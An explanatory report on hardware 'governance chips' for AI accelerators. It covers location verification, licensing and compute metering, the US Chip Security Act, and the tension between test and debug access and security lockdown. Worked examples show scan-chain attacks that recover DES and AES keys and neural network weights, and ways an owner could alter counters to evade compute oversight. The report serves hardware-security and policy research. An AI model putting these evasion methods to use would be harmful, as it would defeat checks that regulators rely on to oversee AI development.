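# Debug and test access versus security lockdown in AI governance chips

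## Governance chips, their makers and their adversaries

A governance chip is an AI accelerator, or a security block attached to one, that can report, verify or limit how its owner uses the accelerator. Accelerators are processors built for the arithmetic of neural networks, and companies install them by the tens of thousands to train and run large AI models. Governments already restrict who may buy the most powerful ones. After the sale, a governance chip would also provide evidence of where it is and what it does, or stop working if its owner broke the terms.

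Hardware attracts this interest because it is hard to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms spread around the world at almost no cost, while advanced chips are physical objects that come from a handful of companies. The report grew out of an August 2024 workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

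Every version of the idea faces the same engineering difficulty. Engineers need to see and change a newly made chip's internal state to find its faults, but an owner who gets the same access can see and change the governance function.

### Three proposed functions

Location verification is the measure legislators are closest to requiring. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and smugglers get around the restrictions by routing chips through third countries. In the most technical version of location verification, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with an identity key that no other chip holds, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server.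 If the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and closer in practice, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre.

An owner can make the chip look farther away than it is by delaying the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. To cheat, the owner would have to copy the identity key into another device and leave that device close to the landmark. The check therefore depends on the key staying inside the chip. It also depends on the chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs its internal controllers, signing only what it should.

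The second function, which O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing, lets a chip perform its high-speed work only while it holds a valid licence. The issuer, which could be a regulator or the chip's maker, signs a short file that names the chip and sets out what it may do. The chip checks the signature against a stored public key, then works until the licence expires or the allowance runs out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes one such design, the embedded off-switch, whose "usage allowance" falls with each authorised computation. An owner could extend a licence indefinitely by turning back the clock or refilling the allowance, or avoid needing one by skipping the licence check.

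Workload measurement is the third function. The chip counts some aspect of its work, such as arithmetic operations, and signs a report of the total. Regulators have a use for this count because they have written rules with thresholds based on it. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Ansari found that neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to check developers' self-reported figures.

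Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre accelerator, already contains counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power. Nvidia's engineers added them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware interfaces can access them. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest route to on-chip metering but the weakest against a hostile owner. Ansari's survey rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D", meaning that it is plausible but has no working prototype.

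The three functions need the same things protected: the identity key, the licence check, the usage counter, the clock, the firmware and the policy settings, such as which limit applies and whose signature counts. Only the identity key has to stay secret. The owner can safely read the rest, but must not be able to change it. A defence that only stops people from reading a chip's contents therefore protects the identity key but leaves everything else exposed to anyone who can write to the chip.

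### Who needs access and who fears it

Two companies are usually involved in making a chip. Nvidia, for example, designs its accelerators, and TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates them. Both need access to the chip's internals. Testers have to separate working chips from defective ones, designers have to track down errors that simulation missed, and specialists may have to find out why a customer's chip failed after a year in service. Makers also have commercial reasons to support governance functions as well as to oppose them. O'Gara and colleagues note that monitoring could help a company stop customers from building training clusters out of cheaper gaming cards, and that trustworthy monitoring might persuade governments to let the company sell in more countries.

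The owner has physical possession of the chip. Most owners don't plan to evade the rules, and they have their own reasons to want debug access closed, since the chip handles confidential data and valuable models. But the design has to withstand an owner who does want to evade them, such as a smuggler's customer, a developer hiding a training run, or a government agency with a secret programme.

The verifying state or regulator does not hold the chip and sees only signed reports from it. It has to rely on the maker having locked the chip properly and on nobody having reopened it since.

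A buyer state, which imports chips designed in a rival's jurisdiction, has the opposite worry, that the chips contain a hidden control such as a secret off-switch or a channel that leaks data. This fear is plausible. O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless designs could give governments a new means of surveillance, and there have already been disputes over alleged backdoors in AI chips. The buyer state would like to open the chip and inspect it, but the verifying state wants that access closed. Under a treaty between two major powers, each government would probably hold both positions, because it would be verifying the other side's chips while suspecting hidden controls in its own.

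### Why possession changes the problem

In ordinary server security, the company that runs the machine defends it by locking the room, recording who connects and replacing anything that looks wrong, while the attacker usually has to work through the network. A governance chip may have to resist its own owner, who has physical access to it. The owner sets the voltage and temperature, decides which messages reach the chip, can cut the power at any instant and can put the bare silicon under a microscope, with nobody from the regulator's side there to notice.

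The owner also has spare chips. O'Gara and colleagues say that some clusters used to train the most advanced models have more than 100,000 H100s. An owner who ruins a hundred chips while learning to attack the design loses less than 0.1% of such a cluster.

But scale also works against the attacker. A training run of 10^26 operations spread over 100,000 chips comes to 10^21 operations on each, so an owner who wants to hide the run has to falsify the count on most of them. A laboratory attack that takes a specialist a day per chip is poorly suited to this, while a debug command that works on every chip of the same model, or a single secret that all the chips share, would suit it very well. For workload measurement at least, a debug port left enabled by mistake may be a bigger danger than laboratory attacks.

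Researchers disagree about how strong the protection must be. O'Gara and colleagues call for resistance to physical attack by well-resourced adversaries, potentially including states. Ansari considers absolute tamper-proofing the wrong standard and argues for tamper evidence, modeled on international nuclear inspections. Under this standard, the owner may be able to break in, but not without leaving signs that an inspector can find. This goal is more realistic, but it requires inspectors who can visit. It also works poorly for debug access, because someone can enter without breaking a seal if the maker's connector remains reachable from outside the sealed part.

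### Test access, debug access and lockdown

Test access is the ability to load values into a chip's internal circuits and read them back to find manufacturing defects. Debug access is the ability to halt a working chip, inspect it and change what it is doing, in order to find errors in its design or software. Lockdown means disabling both kinds of access permanently, or putting them behind an authorisation check, before the chip reaches someone who might misuse them.

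A maker that locks its chips too early loses the means to find faults, including faults in the governance function, but if it locks them late or incompletely, it leaves the owner a way in. This conflict is most severe in the governance block. Engineers have more reason to examine that block than the mature parts of the chip, because it would be new circuitry with no record in the field, and it is also the part that an evasive owner most wants to reach.

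### The Chip Security Act

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exported AI chips harder to smuggle. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server company Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). On 28 June, the bill's sponsor offered a revised version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

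The deadlines have grown longer. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and compares it with the original. The table also includes the June amendment, and all periods in it run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
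| Final rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, with reporting optional |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

After that assessment, the Secretary of Commerce would have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, so the last step could come about four years after enactment. The original bill made that step mandatory, but both 2026 texts leave it to the Secretary. The June amendment also requires a report to Congress within 210 days and proposed regulations within 270.

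None of this mandates governance chips in the full sense. Under the June amendment, a "chip security mechanism" can be a periodic on-site audit, an attestation by a reliable company that it still has all its chips, or a timed exchange with a landmark server through secure software or firmware. The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or a location check that needs physical hardware changes.

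Still, several provisions bear on test and debug access. A company that chooses the attestation route must keep secure control of its chips' operation and disposal. It must also keep secure control of their repair, but only to the extent that it or its subsidiaries do the work or directly supervise it. The reporting rule must give owners reasonable time to "verify or repair" a mechanism that fails. The two-year assessment must examine how easily someone could tamper with or disable each method, whether the method would introduce new vulnerabilities, and what it would cost to defeat it at scale.

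Rehman thinks the timetable is far too slow, while industry groups doubt that the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill who once designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips and objects that the trade associations want validation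 "at a global deployment scale" before anyone may deploy the technology.

The supporters have the better evidence on whether location software can run on current chips. But a prototype on a cooperative owner's machine doesn't show whether the software would withstand an owner who is attacking the chip, and neither Foster's account nor the advocacy group's argument covers that case.

As of 5 December 2026 the Act was not yet law. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and negotiations over the final package continued into December. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including the chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to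 Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) described his approval as the last one needed and cited a Bloomberg report that the package could appear within days. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) was more cautious, and quoted one advocate who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%.

Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year to require licences for operating advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. That would move US legislation from the first function to the second, where the chip itself has to block work and the owner has a much stronger motive to break it.

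Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms for such functions, plus another four years to deploy them widely enough. If that is roughly right, a one-year deadline is too short to develop new hardware, so the first mechanisms under the Act would have to run on chips that companies have already designed, with whatever test and debug access those designs leave open.

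## How engineers test and debug a new chip

A large AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors but only a few thousand electrical contacts, and most of those carry power. Almost none of the chip's internal activity is visible from outside, so engineers add circuits to read and set internal values. These circuits can take up 20% or more of a chip's area, according to *Post-Silicon Validation in the SoC Era* (Mishra, Morad and Ziv, 2017), a tutorial on checking manufactured chips for design errors.

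Engineers use test and debug access to look for two kinds of fault. A manufacturing defect, such as a broken wire, affects a single chip, so the maker has to test every chip it produces. A design error affects every copy, so engineers can look for it on a few samples, but they need to see much more of what the chip is doing.

### Scan testing

A digital chip keeps its state in storage cells that hold one bit each. Logic circuits between the cells compute the next values, which the cells store at each clock tick. To make the chip testable, designers give each cell a second input, wired to the cell before it, and a switch that selects between the two inputs. Switching to the second input links the cells into a scan chain, in which bits enter at one end, move one cell per tick and leave at the other.

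Suppose a chain has four cells, A, B, C and D. In normal operation, A takes the opposite of D, B becomes 1 only if A and C are both 1, C copies B, and D copies A. The tester loads a pattern, lets the logic run for one tick and reads the result.

| Tick | What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shift in 1 | 1 | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | Shift in 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| 3 | Shift in 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | ? |
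| 4 | Shift in 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Capture | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6–9 | Shift out | | | | |

D is nearest the exit, so the tester reads 1, 0, 1, 0. If a broken wire makes the logic feeding B always receive a 0 from A, then B captures 0 and the tester reads 1, 0, 0, 0. The wrong third bit shows that the chip is defective and the fault is in the logic feeding B.

Real chains are much longer. With 1,000 cells in a chain, each pattern takes about 1,000 ticks to load, and the previous result shifts out as the new pattern shifts in. So 10,000 patterns take about 10 million ticks, or 0.2 seconds at 50 MHz. A chip with a million cells can have 1,000 such chains, and because the tester loads them in parallel, the whole test still takes about 0.2 seconds. If all the cells were in one chain, it would take more than three minutes.

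Scan works just as well on a chip that has been running. An engineer can stop the chip, switch it to test mode and shift out the cells' contents, or load new values and let it continue. Scan gives the same access to cells that hold parts of a secret key, which is why attackers have used scan chains to steal keys.

### JTAG, debuggers, trace and self-test

In the factory, a test machine connects directly to the scan pins. Once the chip is on a circuit board, those pins are hard to reach, so engineers use JTAG, a standard serial port with four wires and an optional fifth for reset. The engineer shifts in an instruction code, which selects one of the chip's internal registers, and then shifts data through that register. The standard instructions are fairly harmless, such as those that read the chip's model number or check the soldered joints between chips.

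The standard also lets makers add private instructions, which they don't have to document. These can connect the port to the internal scan chains, the fuses or a special manufacturer mode. Unless the chip requires authentication, an owner who learns an instruction's code can use it as the maker does. Someone assessing a governance chip would need the full list of instructions, because the public documentation may leave out the dangerous ones.

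One port can reach most of the chip. Designers assemble large chips from blocks, many bought from other companies. Backer, Hély and Karri, in *SoC Security Through the Life Cycle*, show how designers put a test "wrapper" with its own small instruction register around each block and connect the wrappers with a shared test bus. A governance block wrapped in the usual way would also be on that bus.

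Processor debug gives access to the firmware running on an accelerator's small internal processors. A debugger can halt one of these processors, read and write its registers and memory, and run its program one instruction at a time. This is the most convenient kind of access for an engineer, and probably also for an owner trying to evade oversight, who could change a usage counter with a single write without understanding the underlying circuits.

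Halting a processor also changes the timing, and some errors appear only at full speed. To find those, engineers use a trace buffer, a small on-chip memory that records selected signals while the chip runs. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a buffer that holds 128 signals for 2,048 clock cycles, or about two microseconds at 1 GHz. The buffer has to be on the chip because JTAG, which runs at megahertz speeds, can't carry the data out as fast as the chip produces it.

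Engineers can work out signal values that the buffer didn't record. For instance, if the output of an AND gate was 1, both its inputs must have been 1. In one eight-cell example from the tutorial, ten recorded values let engineers recover 16 others. This helps with debugging but makes secrets harder to protect, because signals that depend on a key may expose it even if the designer leaves the key's own signals out of the trace.

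Built-in self-test (BIST) reveals the least, because only a pass or fail result has to leave the chip. A circuit on the chip generates test patterns, applies them, compresses the responses into a short signature and compares it with the expected one. BIST works well for memory, which has a regular structure, but less well for general logic. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, lists its weaknesses for general logic: long test times, poor coverage, trouble with unknown values, and patterns that engineers cannot update after manufacture. A fail result also gives little information about where the fault is, so BIST can sort good chips from bad but is poor for debugging.

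### From the wafer to the returned chip

| Stage | What engineers want to know | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer and package test | Did the factory make this chip correctly? | Scan and BIST on every chip |
| Bring-up | Can the first chips run at all? | Nearly everything, with security features off |
| Post-silicon validation | Does the design work with real software? | Processor debug, trace and scan on sample chips |
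| System test | Does the finished server work? | Ordinary workloads, with debug for failures |
| Field use | Has a working chip gone bad, or does it need a patch? | Error reports, firmware updates, sometimes scan |
| Return | Why did this chip fail? | Scan and debug on a chip that left the factory locked |

At wafer test, fine probes touch each chip before the wafer is cut up, so that the maker doesn't pay to package defective ones. The maker tests the chips again after packaging. Mitra and colleagues say that manufacturers often regard spending more than several minutes per chip at this stage as impractical. The test patterns also have to produce the same results on the real chip as in the design model, so a security lock that altered the chip's responses in test mode would make good chips look defective.

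Bring-up starts when the first chips arrive in the laboratory. If a chip doesn't power on, its debug circuits usually don't work either. According to Mishra and colleagues, engineers then put it on a special board and turn off most of its complex features, such as power management, security and the normal start-up process. They typically need a few days to a week to find a configuration that powers on reliably, and then several weeks to turn the features back on step by step.

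During bring-up, the designers of a governance chip need a way to run it without its security features, because nobody knows yet whether those features work. If the chip can't start without passing a faulty licence check, the engineers may have no way to find the fault. But if the chips shipped to customers still have this bypass, their owners can use it too.

Validation takes advantage of the chip's speed, since a detailed simulation runs about a billion times slower. An operating system that starts in seconds on the chip would take years to start in the simulator. However, engineers can watch only a hundred or so signals at a time on the chip, while a simulation lets them watch any signal. When something fails, they first try to make the failure repeatable. Then they look for a shorter sequence of events that triggers it and that they can replay in simulation.

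Engineers can't manufacture a new version of the chip for every error, so they work around each one by disabling or reconfiguring the faulty part, then carry on looking for others. To do this, they need to be able to change the chip's behaviour as well as observe it. If the governance block had an error, they would probably want to turn it off and continue testing the rest of the chip.

The chip's designer is not the only company that can use debug access. Backer and colleagues list the equipment manufacturer and the contractors that assemble and test the chips as users during validation, and add operating-system vendors and outside software developers once the product is in the field. Any of these companies could leak a tool or a password, even if the designer is careful.

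### How often the first chips fail

First-silicon success means that the first version of a chip to come back from the factory is good enough for production. It has become rare, and most projects need several versions. *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group, found that only 5% of respondents working on non-reprogrammable chips reported first-silicon success in 2026, down from 14.4% in 2024. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* gives earlier figures of 32% in 2020 and 24% in 2022.

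The survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the comparison between 2024 and 2026 is more reliable than the longer trend. Siemens EDA counted 320 participants working on this kind of chip in 2026, so 5% would be only 16 people. The company sells software for finding design errors, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. Even if the true rate were several times higher, most projects would still need to find and fix something after the first chips arrived.

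The survey is also fairly relevant to governance chips, because many participants work on processors, GPUs and AI accelerators. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a chip can pass every separate check and still fail when its firmware, workloads, power behaviour and security features interact. Some of these interactions appear only at bring-up. A licence check or usage meter combines new circuitry, firmware and cryptography, so it could fail in the same way.

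The decline is especially pronounced among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the operators of the largest data centres, according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. Such companies make it harder to give debug access to a chip's maker but not its owner. Google, for example, designs accelerators and runs them in its own data centres, so the engineers who need to debug them work for the owner.

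Experienced designers run into trouble too, as Nvidia did with Blackwell, the successor to the H100's generation. In August 2024, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the company had shipped customer samples and had changed the chip's mask to improve production yield (The Next Platform, 2024). A mask is the template that prints a layer of circuitry onto the silicon, and yield is the share of chips that come out usable. Fortune (2024) noted that The Information had reported a design flaw earlier that month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "there were no functional changes necessary", according to Quartz.

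If Huang is right, Blackwell did the correct computations, but too few of the chips made were usable. The case therefore supports the need for manufacturing test more than for processor debug, because manufacturing test measures yield and helps engineers find out why it is low.

### Chips that fail after leaving the factory

Factory tests miss many defective chips, and other chips develop defects later. This is a problem for one simple proposal for governance chips, which is to finish all testing at the factory and then permanently disable every test and debug path.

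Mitra and colleagues estimate that manufacturing tests miss defects in about 5,000 of every million computing chips in Google's data centres, while the industry expects 500 or fewer. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer. At those rates, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would contain about 500 defective chips over its lifetime, and about 100 of them would silently corrupt data.

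The errors are frequent enough to matter. Google's engineers inserted checks into thousands of AI training workloads on accelerators already known to be defective, and the median chip gave a wrong result about once every 1,100 hours (a month and a half) of checked running time. The rate of chips causing silent corruption ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across Google's 11 computing platforms. Newer generations were not clearly better than older ones, even though they went through more testing.

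On one widely used server platform, Google found most of the defective machines after deploying them. A few days of testing before deployment caught 12%, and tests on deployed machines caught another 29%. Crashes and other warning signs revealed 49%, and checks built into important software found the last 10%.

Google sends fewer than 10% of its defective chips back to their makers for detailed analysis. Of those, 29% failed factory tests that they had passed when new, so better factory testing alone won't solve the problem. Google chooses which chips to return, so the 29% figure may not hold for defective chips in general. Makers couldn't reproduce the fault in another 36% of the returned chips, partly because they often can't run a customer's full workload in their own laboratories.

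Several companies now run scan tests on chips that are already in data centres. *Deterministic in-fleet scan test for a cloud computing platform* (Trock, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Amazon Web Services that uses the same on-chip circuitry for factory and field tests. Mitra and colleagues list similar systems from Intel and Nvidia. They favour an approach in which the machine stores compressed patterns and expected answers in flash memory outside the chip. Special hardware loads the patterns into part of the chip, runs the test and checks the result, while the rest of the chip can keep working. An earlier study they cite reported overheads of 1% in chip area, 1% in power and 3% in performance while tests run alongside normal work.

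A chipmaker that permanently disabled its scan chains would have to give this up. It would also lose much of its ability to find out why returned chips had failed, and so to improve its factory tests. Large customers would object to these losses.

But most of the defective machines in the Google data came to light through ordinary software, crashes and error reports, none of which requires access to the scan chains, so the data don't show that field testing has to use scan. Mitra and colleagues think scan could do better because engineers can measure how thoroughly it covers a circuit, though they acknowledge that people in the industry sometimes dispute how well it catches the defects that escape testing today. There is strong evidence that chips need testing throughout their lives, but weaker evidence that this testing has to include scan.

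Field scan also doesn't require an open port, because the test hardware can run entirely inside the machine. For a governance chip, the weak point would be the flash memory that stores the test patterns. An owner who could replace the patterns might be able to load chosen values into the chip's cells, so the chip would have to check a signature on them before using them.

Another option is to leave the governance block out of the field test. If defects were spread evenly across the chip and the block took up 0.1% of its area, Google's rate would imply that about five chips per million have a defect in that block, or one such chip for every two clusters of 100,000 chips. This estimate is rough because defects may not be evenly spread, and a faulty block could make an honest owner appear to be cheating. Even so, it suggests that a maker could close scan access to a small governance block with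 little loss of reliability, while keeping it for the much larger arithmetic units. This only works if the block is separate from those units. A usage meter that relies on counters spread through them would still be exposed through scan access.

### How late security changes break debug

*Correctness and security at odds* (Ray, Yang and colleagues, 2015) argues that validation requires hardware that lets engineers observe and control a chip while it runs, and that this same hardware makes the chip vulnerable to sometimes subtle attacks. It also argues that reducing the danger while keeping the chip debuggable takes close cooperation between the security, validation, testing and architecture teams.

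It is not enough to list the chip's secrets, hide those and leave everything else visible, partly because nobody knows in advance where the errors will be. Engineers have to choose which signals to make visible while they are still designing the chip, and they mostly rely on experience. The people choosing often know little about the security rules, which may arrive late in the project. Depending on how cautious the team is, it then either removes access that it will later need or leaves access that an attacker could use.

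Because of the wiring, a security restriction on one block can also cut off debug signals from another. Suppose engineers want to watch a harmless signal in an accelerator's memory controller, and the wire carrying it to the trace buffer passes through the governance block. If the security team rules late in the project that no debug data may leave the governance block, the engineers lose the memory controller's signal too, although the rule does not mention it. The designers may not have been able to foresee this, because the wire's route depends on the physical layout, which they settle late. Mishra and colleagues describe the same effect with power management, where switching off one block cuts the debug path of another that is still running.

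Engineers usually discover that a debug signal is missing only when they can't explain an error. Restoring it means redesigning and remanufacturing the chip, which is typically impractical. Adding a debug signal late is also risky. If engineers add one to the second version of a chip after struggling to debug the first, someone has to check again whether the signal exposes anything secret.

If governance rules set a legal deadline of a year or two, chip makers would be tempted to add a governance block to a design that is already well advanced, with the debug signals chosen and much of the layout fixed. That would be a large, late security change, the kind most likely to break something. Planning the governance function and its debug access together from the start would be safer, but that probably means waiting for a new chip generation.

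Better debug hardware can partly ease the conflict between debug access and security. Backer and colleagues propose a trace system in which each secret's owner marks the memory addresses that hold it and specifies which debuggers may see them. The chip checks the debugger's identity and replaces forbidden values with zeros, leaving the rest of the trace useful. They estimate that the extra circuitry would take 6% of the area and power of an ARM9, a small processor core from the 1990s, an amount that would be negligible on an AI accelerator. But the filter controls only what a debugger can read, so in a governance chip it would help protect only the identity key.

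## Stealing and altering data through scan chains

A scan chain reveals whatever its cells hold. Leaving out the cells that store a secret key isn't enough to protect the key, because other cells in the chain hold values that the chip has computed from it. An attacker who reads those values can often work out the key.

Yang, Wu and Karri (2004) published the first attack of this kind in *Scan Based Side Channel Attack on Dedicated Hardware Implementations*. They targeted DES, an encryption standard the US government adopted in 1977. According to Design & Reuse's *Scan design called portal for hackers*, the attack works even if the chip keeps its key in secure memory and the attacker doesn't know how the scan chain is arranged.

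Yang, Wu and Karri note in *Secure Scan* that attackers had already used JTAG to read the secret "Boxkeys" of several types of satellite TV receiver, which let them watch channels they hadn't paid for. Those attackers could read the keys directly, whereas the research attacks target chips that were designed more carefully.

### Stopping DES after one round

Ciphers such as DES scramble data in repeated rounds, each of which mixes in part of the key. After all 16 rounds of DES, every output bit depends on the whole key in a complicated way, but after one round each bit depends on only a few key bits. An attacker who can stop the chip after one round and read its cells can therefore recover the key much more easily.

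*High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security* (Pearce, Karri and Tan, 2023) works through the attack on an emulated chip. The chip splits a 64-bit input between two 32-bit registers, L and R, and runs one round per clock tick. Its key material is stored in read-only memory outside the scan chain. The chain has 192 cells, and the attacker doesn't know their order.

The attacker first works out where the registers' bits sit in the scan chain. An input with a single 1 produces a single 1 somewhere in the chain, and after another clock cycle a second 1 appears where that bit has moved into L or R. Repeating this for all 64 input bits gives a complete map.

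The next step uses the structure of a DES round. The chip expands R to 48 bits and XORs it with a 48-bit round key, which gives 1 wherever the two differ and 0 elsewhere. It then splits the result into eight six-bit pieces and looks up each piece in its own table, called an S-box. Each S-box returns four bits, and each of its 16 possible outputs comes from four of its 64 possible inputs.

Seeing the output of an S-box lets the attacker narrow the corresponding six key bits from 64 possible values to four. In the tutorial's example, an all-zero input makes the first S-box return 1, so the key bits must be 000110, 001111, 100010 or 101101. A second chosen input eliminates at least two of these, and if two remain, a third identifies the correct one. The same three inputs work on all eight S-boxes at once, so they reveal all 48 bits of the round key.

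A DES key has 56 bits, so eight bits remain unknown, which leaves 256 keys to try. The whole attack takes 67 chosen inputs and at most 256 trial encryptions, compared with up to 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion) trials without scan access.

More complicated designs give little extra protection. If the chain also contains control cells, the attacker can recognise them because they go through the same sequence whatever the input. If the chip doesn't reset to all zeros, the attacker can run a fixed input through it to reach a known starting state.

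### Working out one byte of an AES key

AES, the successor to DES, encrypts 128 bits at a time and most commonly uses a 128-bit key and ten rounds. In the hardware that Yang and colleagues studied, the chip combines the input with the user's key and completes the first round within one clock tick. That round also mixes in a second key, so the cells depend on two unknown keys, but comparing two states removes one of them.

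Call one byte of the input *a*, the matching byte of the user's key *k*, and their XOR *b*, so that *b* = *a* ⊕ *k*. The chip puts *b* through an S-box and a mixing step that spreads it over four bytes, *e*. It then combines *e* with four bytes of the second round key, *r*, and stores the result, *f* = *e* ⊕ *r*, in 32 cells. If the attacker runs two inputs that differ only in *a*, then

*f*₁ ⊕ *f*₂ = (*e*₁ ⊕ *r*) ⊕ (*e*₂ ⊕ *r*) = *e*₁ ⊕ *e*₂

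and the second round key has cancelled out. The number of cells that change between the two runs now depends only on *b*₁ and *b*₂.

The attacker has to know which 32 cells to watch, but not their order, since a count is enough. The attacker can find these cells by changing *a* a few times and noting which positions in the chain change. In the researchers' simulation, this took six inputs on average and 15 at worst.

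The attacker then tries pairs of values for *a* that differ only in the last bit, such as 184 and 185. The corresponding values of *b* also differ only in the last bit, so they form one of 128 possible pairs. Between seven and 25 cells change, and most counts fit several pairs. Four counts fit only one pair each:

| Cells that change | Values of *b* |
|---|---|
| 9 | 226 and 227 |
| 12 | 242 and 243 |
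| 23 | 122 and 123 |
| 24 | 130 and 131 |

Suppose the hidden key byte is 90. When the attacker tries 184 and 185, the chip computes 184 ⊕ 90 = 226 and 185 ⊕ 90 = 227. The S-box turns these into 152 and 17, which differ in three bits. The mixing step turns that difference into four bytes containing two, one, three and three 1s, so nine cells change. The attacker looks up nine in the table, finds 226 and 227, and XORs each with 184 to get two possible key bytes, 184 ⊕ 226 = 90 and 184 ⊕ 227 = 91.

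Both candidates remain because the count doesn't show which input produced 226. Two candidates for each of the 16 key bytes make 65,536 possible keys, which a computer can check against one known encryption in a fraction of a second.

Yang and colleagues estimate that finding a useful pair takes 32 attempts per byte on average, and that recovering the full key takes 544 chosen inputs. They allow 24 inputs for locating the cells and 512 for the key, which adds up to 536, not 544, and they count each pair as one input. Counting both members of each pair gives about 1,050. The difference hardly matters to an attacker, because reading a 1,000-cell chain 1,050 times at 50 MHz takes about 0.02 seconds.

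A governance chip would probably sign its reports with a public-key algorithm instead of AES. Researchers have also extended scan attacks to public-key algorithms, including the elliptic-curve algorithms that many devices use for signatures.

### Reading an AI model's weights

Scan attacks also work on the arithmetic of a neural network. In *Stealing Neural Network Models through the Scan Chain*, Potluri and Aysu consider a testing contractor who wants to copy the model on an AI chip but can read only the register that holds each neuron's output.

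A typical neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. With a single nonzero input *c*, the output is max(0, *wc* + *b*), where *w* is the weight and *b* now stands for the bias. The attacker raises *c* until the output is safely above zero, reads it, adds a small amount δ to *c*, and reads it again. The output changes by δ*w*, so dividing the change by δ gives the weight. In one example, the attack recovered a weight of 0.0385 and a bias of −0.0236. Later layers take more work because the attacker can control their inputs only through the layers before them.

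On average, the scan attack extracted parameters more than 200 times as accurately as three published attacks that only query a model from outside, and it needed at least 24 times fewer queries. Jiang, Potluri and Ho followed up in *Scalable Scan-Chain-Based Extraction of Neural Network Models* with a method meant for larger networks.

This is the closest published evidence to an attack on an AI accelerator, but it concerns small chips that run models on devices. The first paper's main example is a simple network trained to recognise handwritten digits. A data-centre accelerator runs much larger models and processes many values at once, so applying the result to an H100 is an inference.

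### Reading state and writing it

All these attacks read state, so in a governance chip they would threaten the identity key. Scan also lets an attacker write state, which could allow them to forge a counter or a permission without knowing any secret.

Shifting bits into a scan chain pushes out everything it already holds, so an attacker who wants to alter one value in a running chip has to read out the whole chain, change a few bits, and shift everything back in. A defence that scrambles or erases the contents as they pass through the chain would therefore interfere with altering data as well as stealing it. Pearce and colleagues point out that some chips have more barriers to scanning values in than to scanning them out.

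Researchers have mostly judged scan defences by whether a key leaks. A defence for a governance chip must also prevent attackers from altering data, and some well-regarded defences do this badly.

### Closing the scan pins

The simplest defence is to disconnect the scan chain from the chip's pins. A maker can leave the scan contacts unwired when it packages the chip, or blow fuses after the factory test to break the connection.

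This takes up almost no chip area and doesn't reduce the coverage of the factory test. But after that test, engineers can no longer use those pins to debug the chip or find out why it failed. Scan tests in the field then require a separate internal path on the chip, as in the systems that Amazon and others use in their data centres.

An attacker with enough time and physical access can defeat this defence. Pearce and colleagues note that people can break open a package to reach contacts that the maker left unwired, and that fuses, protection bits and passwords can also fail. Someone with laboratory equipment may not need the scan chain. *Defense-in-Depth* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) argues that an attacker with the probes and laser microscopes that chipmakers use for failure analysis should be able to read a key from the chip's internal wiring.

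An attacker has to repeat this work on each chip, so closing the pins helps more against mass evasion than against a determined attack on a few chips.

### Clearing registers when the mode changes

In the attacks on DES and AES, the attacker runs the chip normally for one or two clock cycles, then switches it to test mode and reads the data left in the scan cells. A chip can prevent this by resetting all its scan cells whenever it changes mode. Alrahis, Yasin and colleagues (2019) say in *ScanSAT* that many Intel chips do this.

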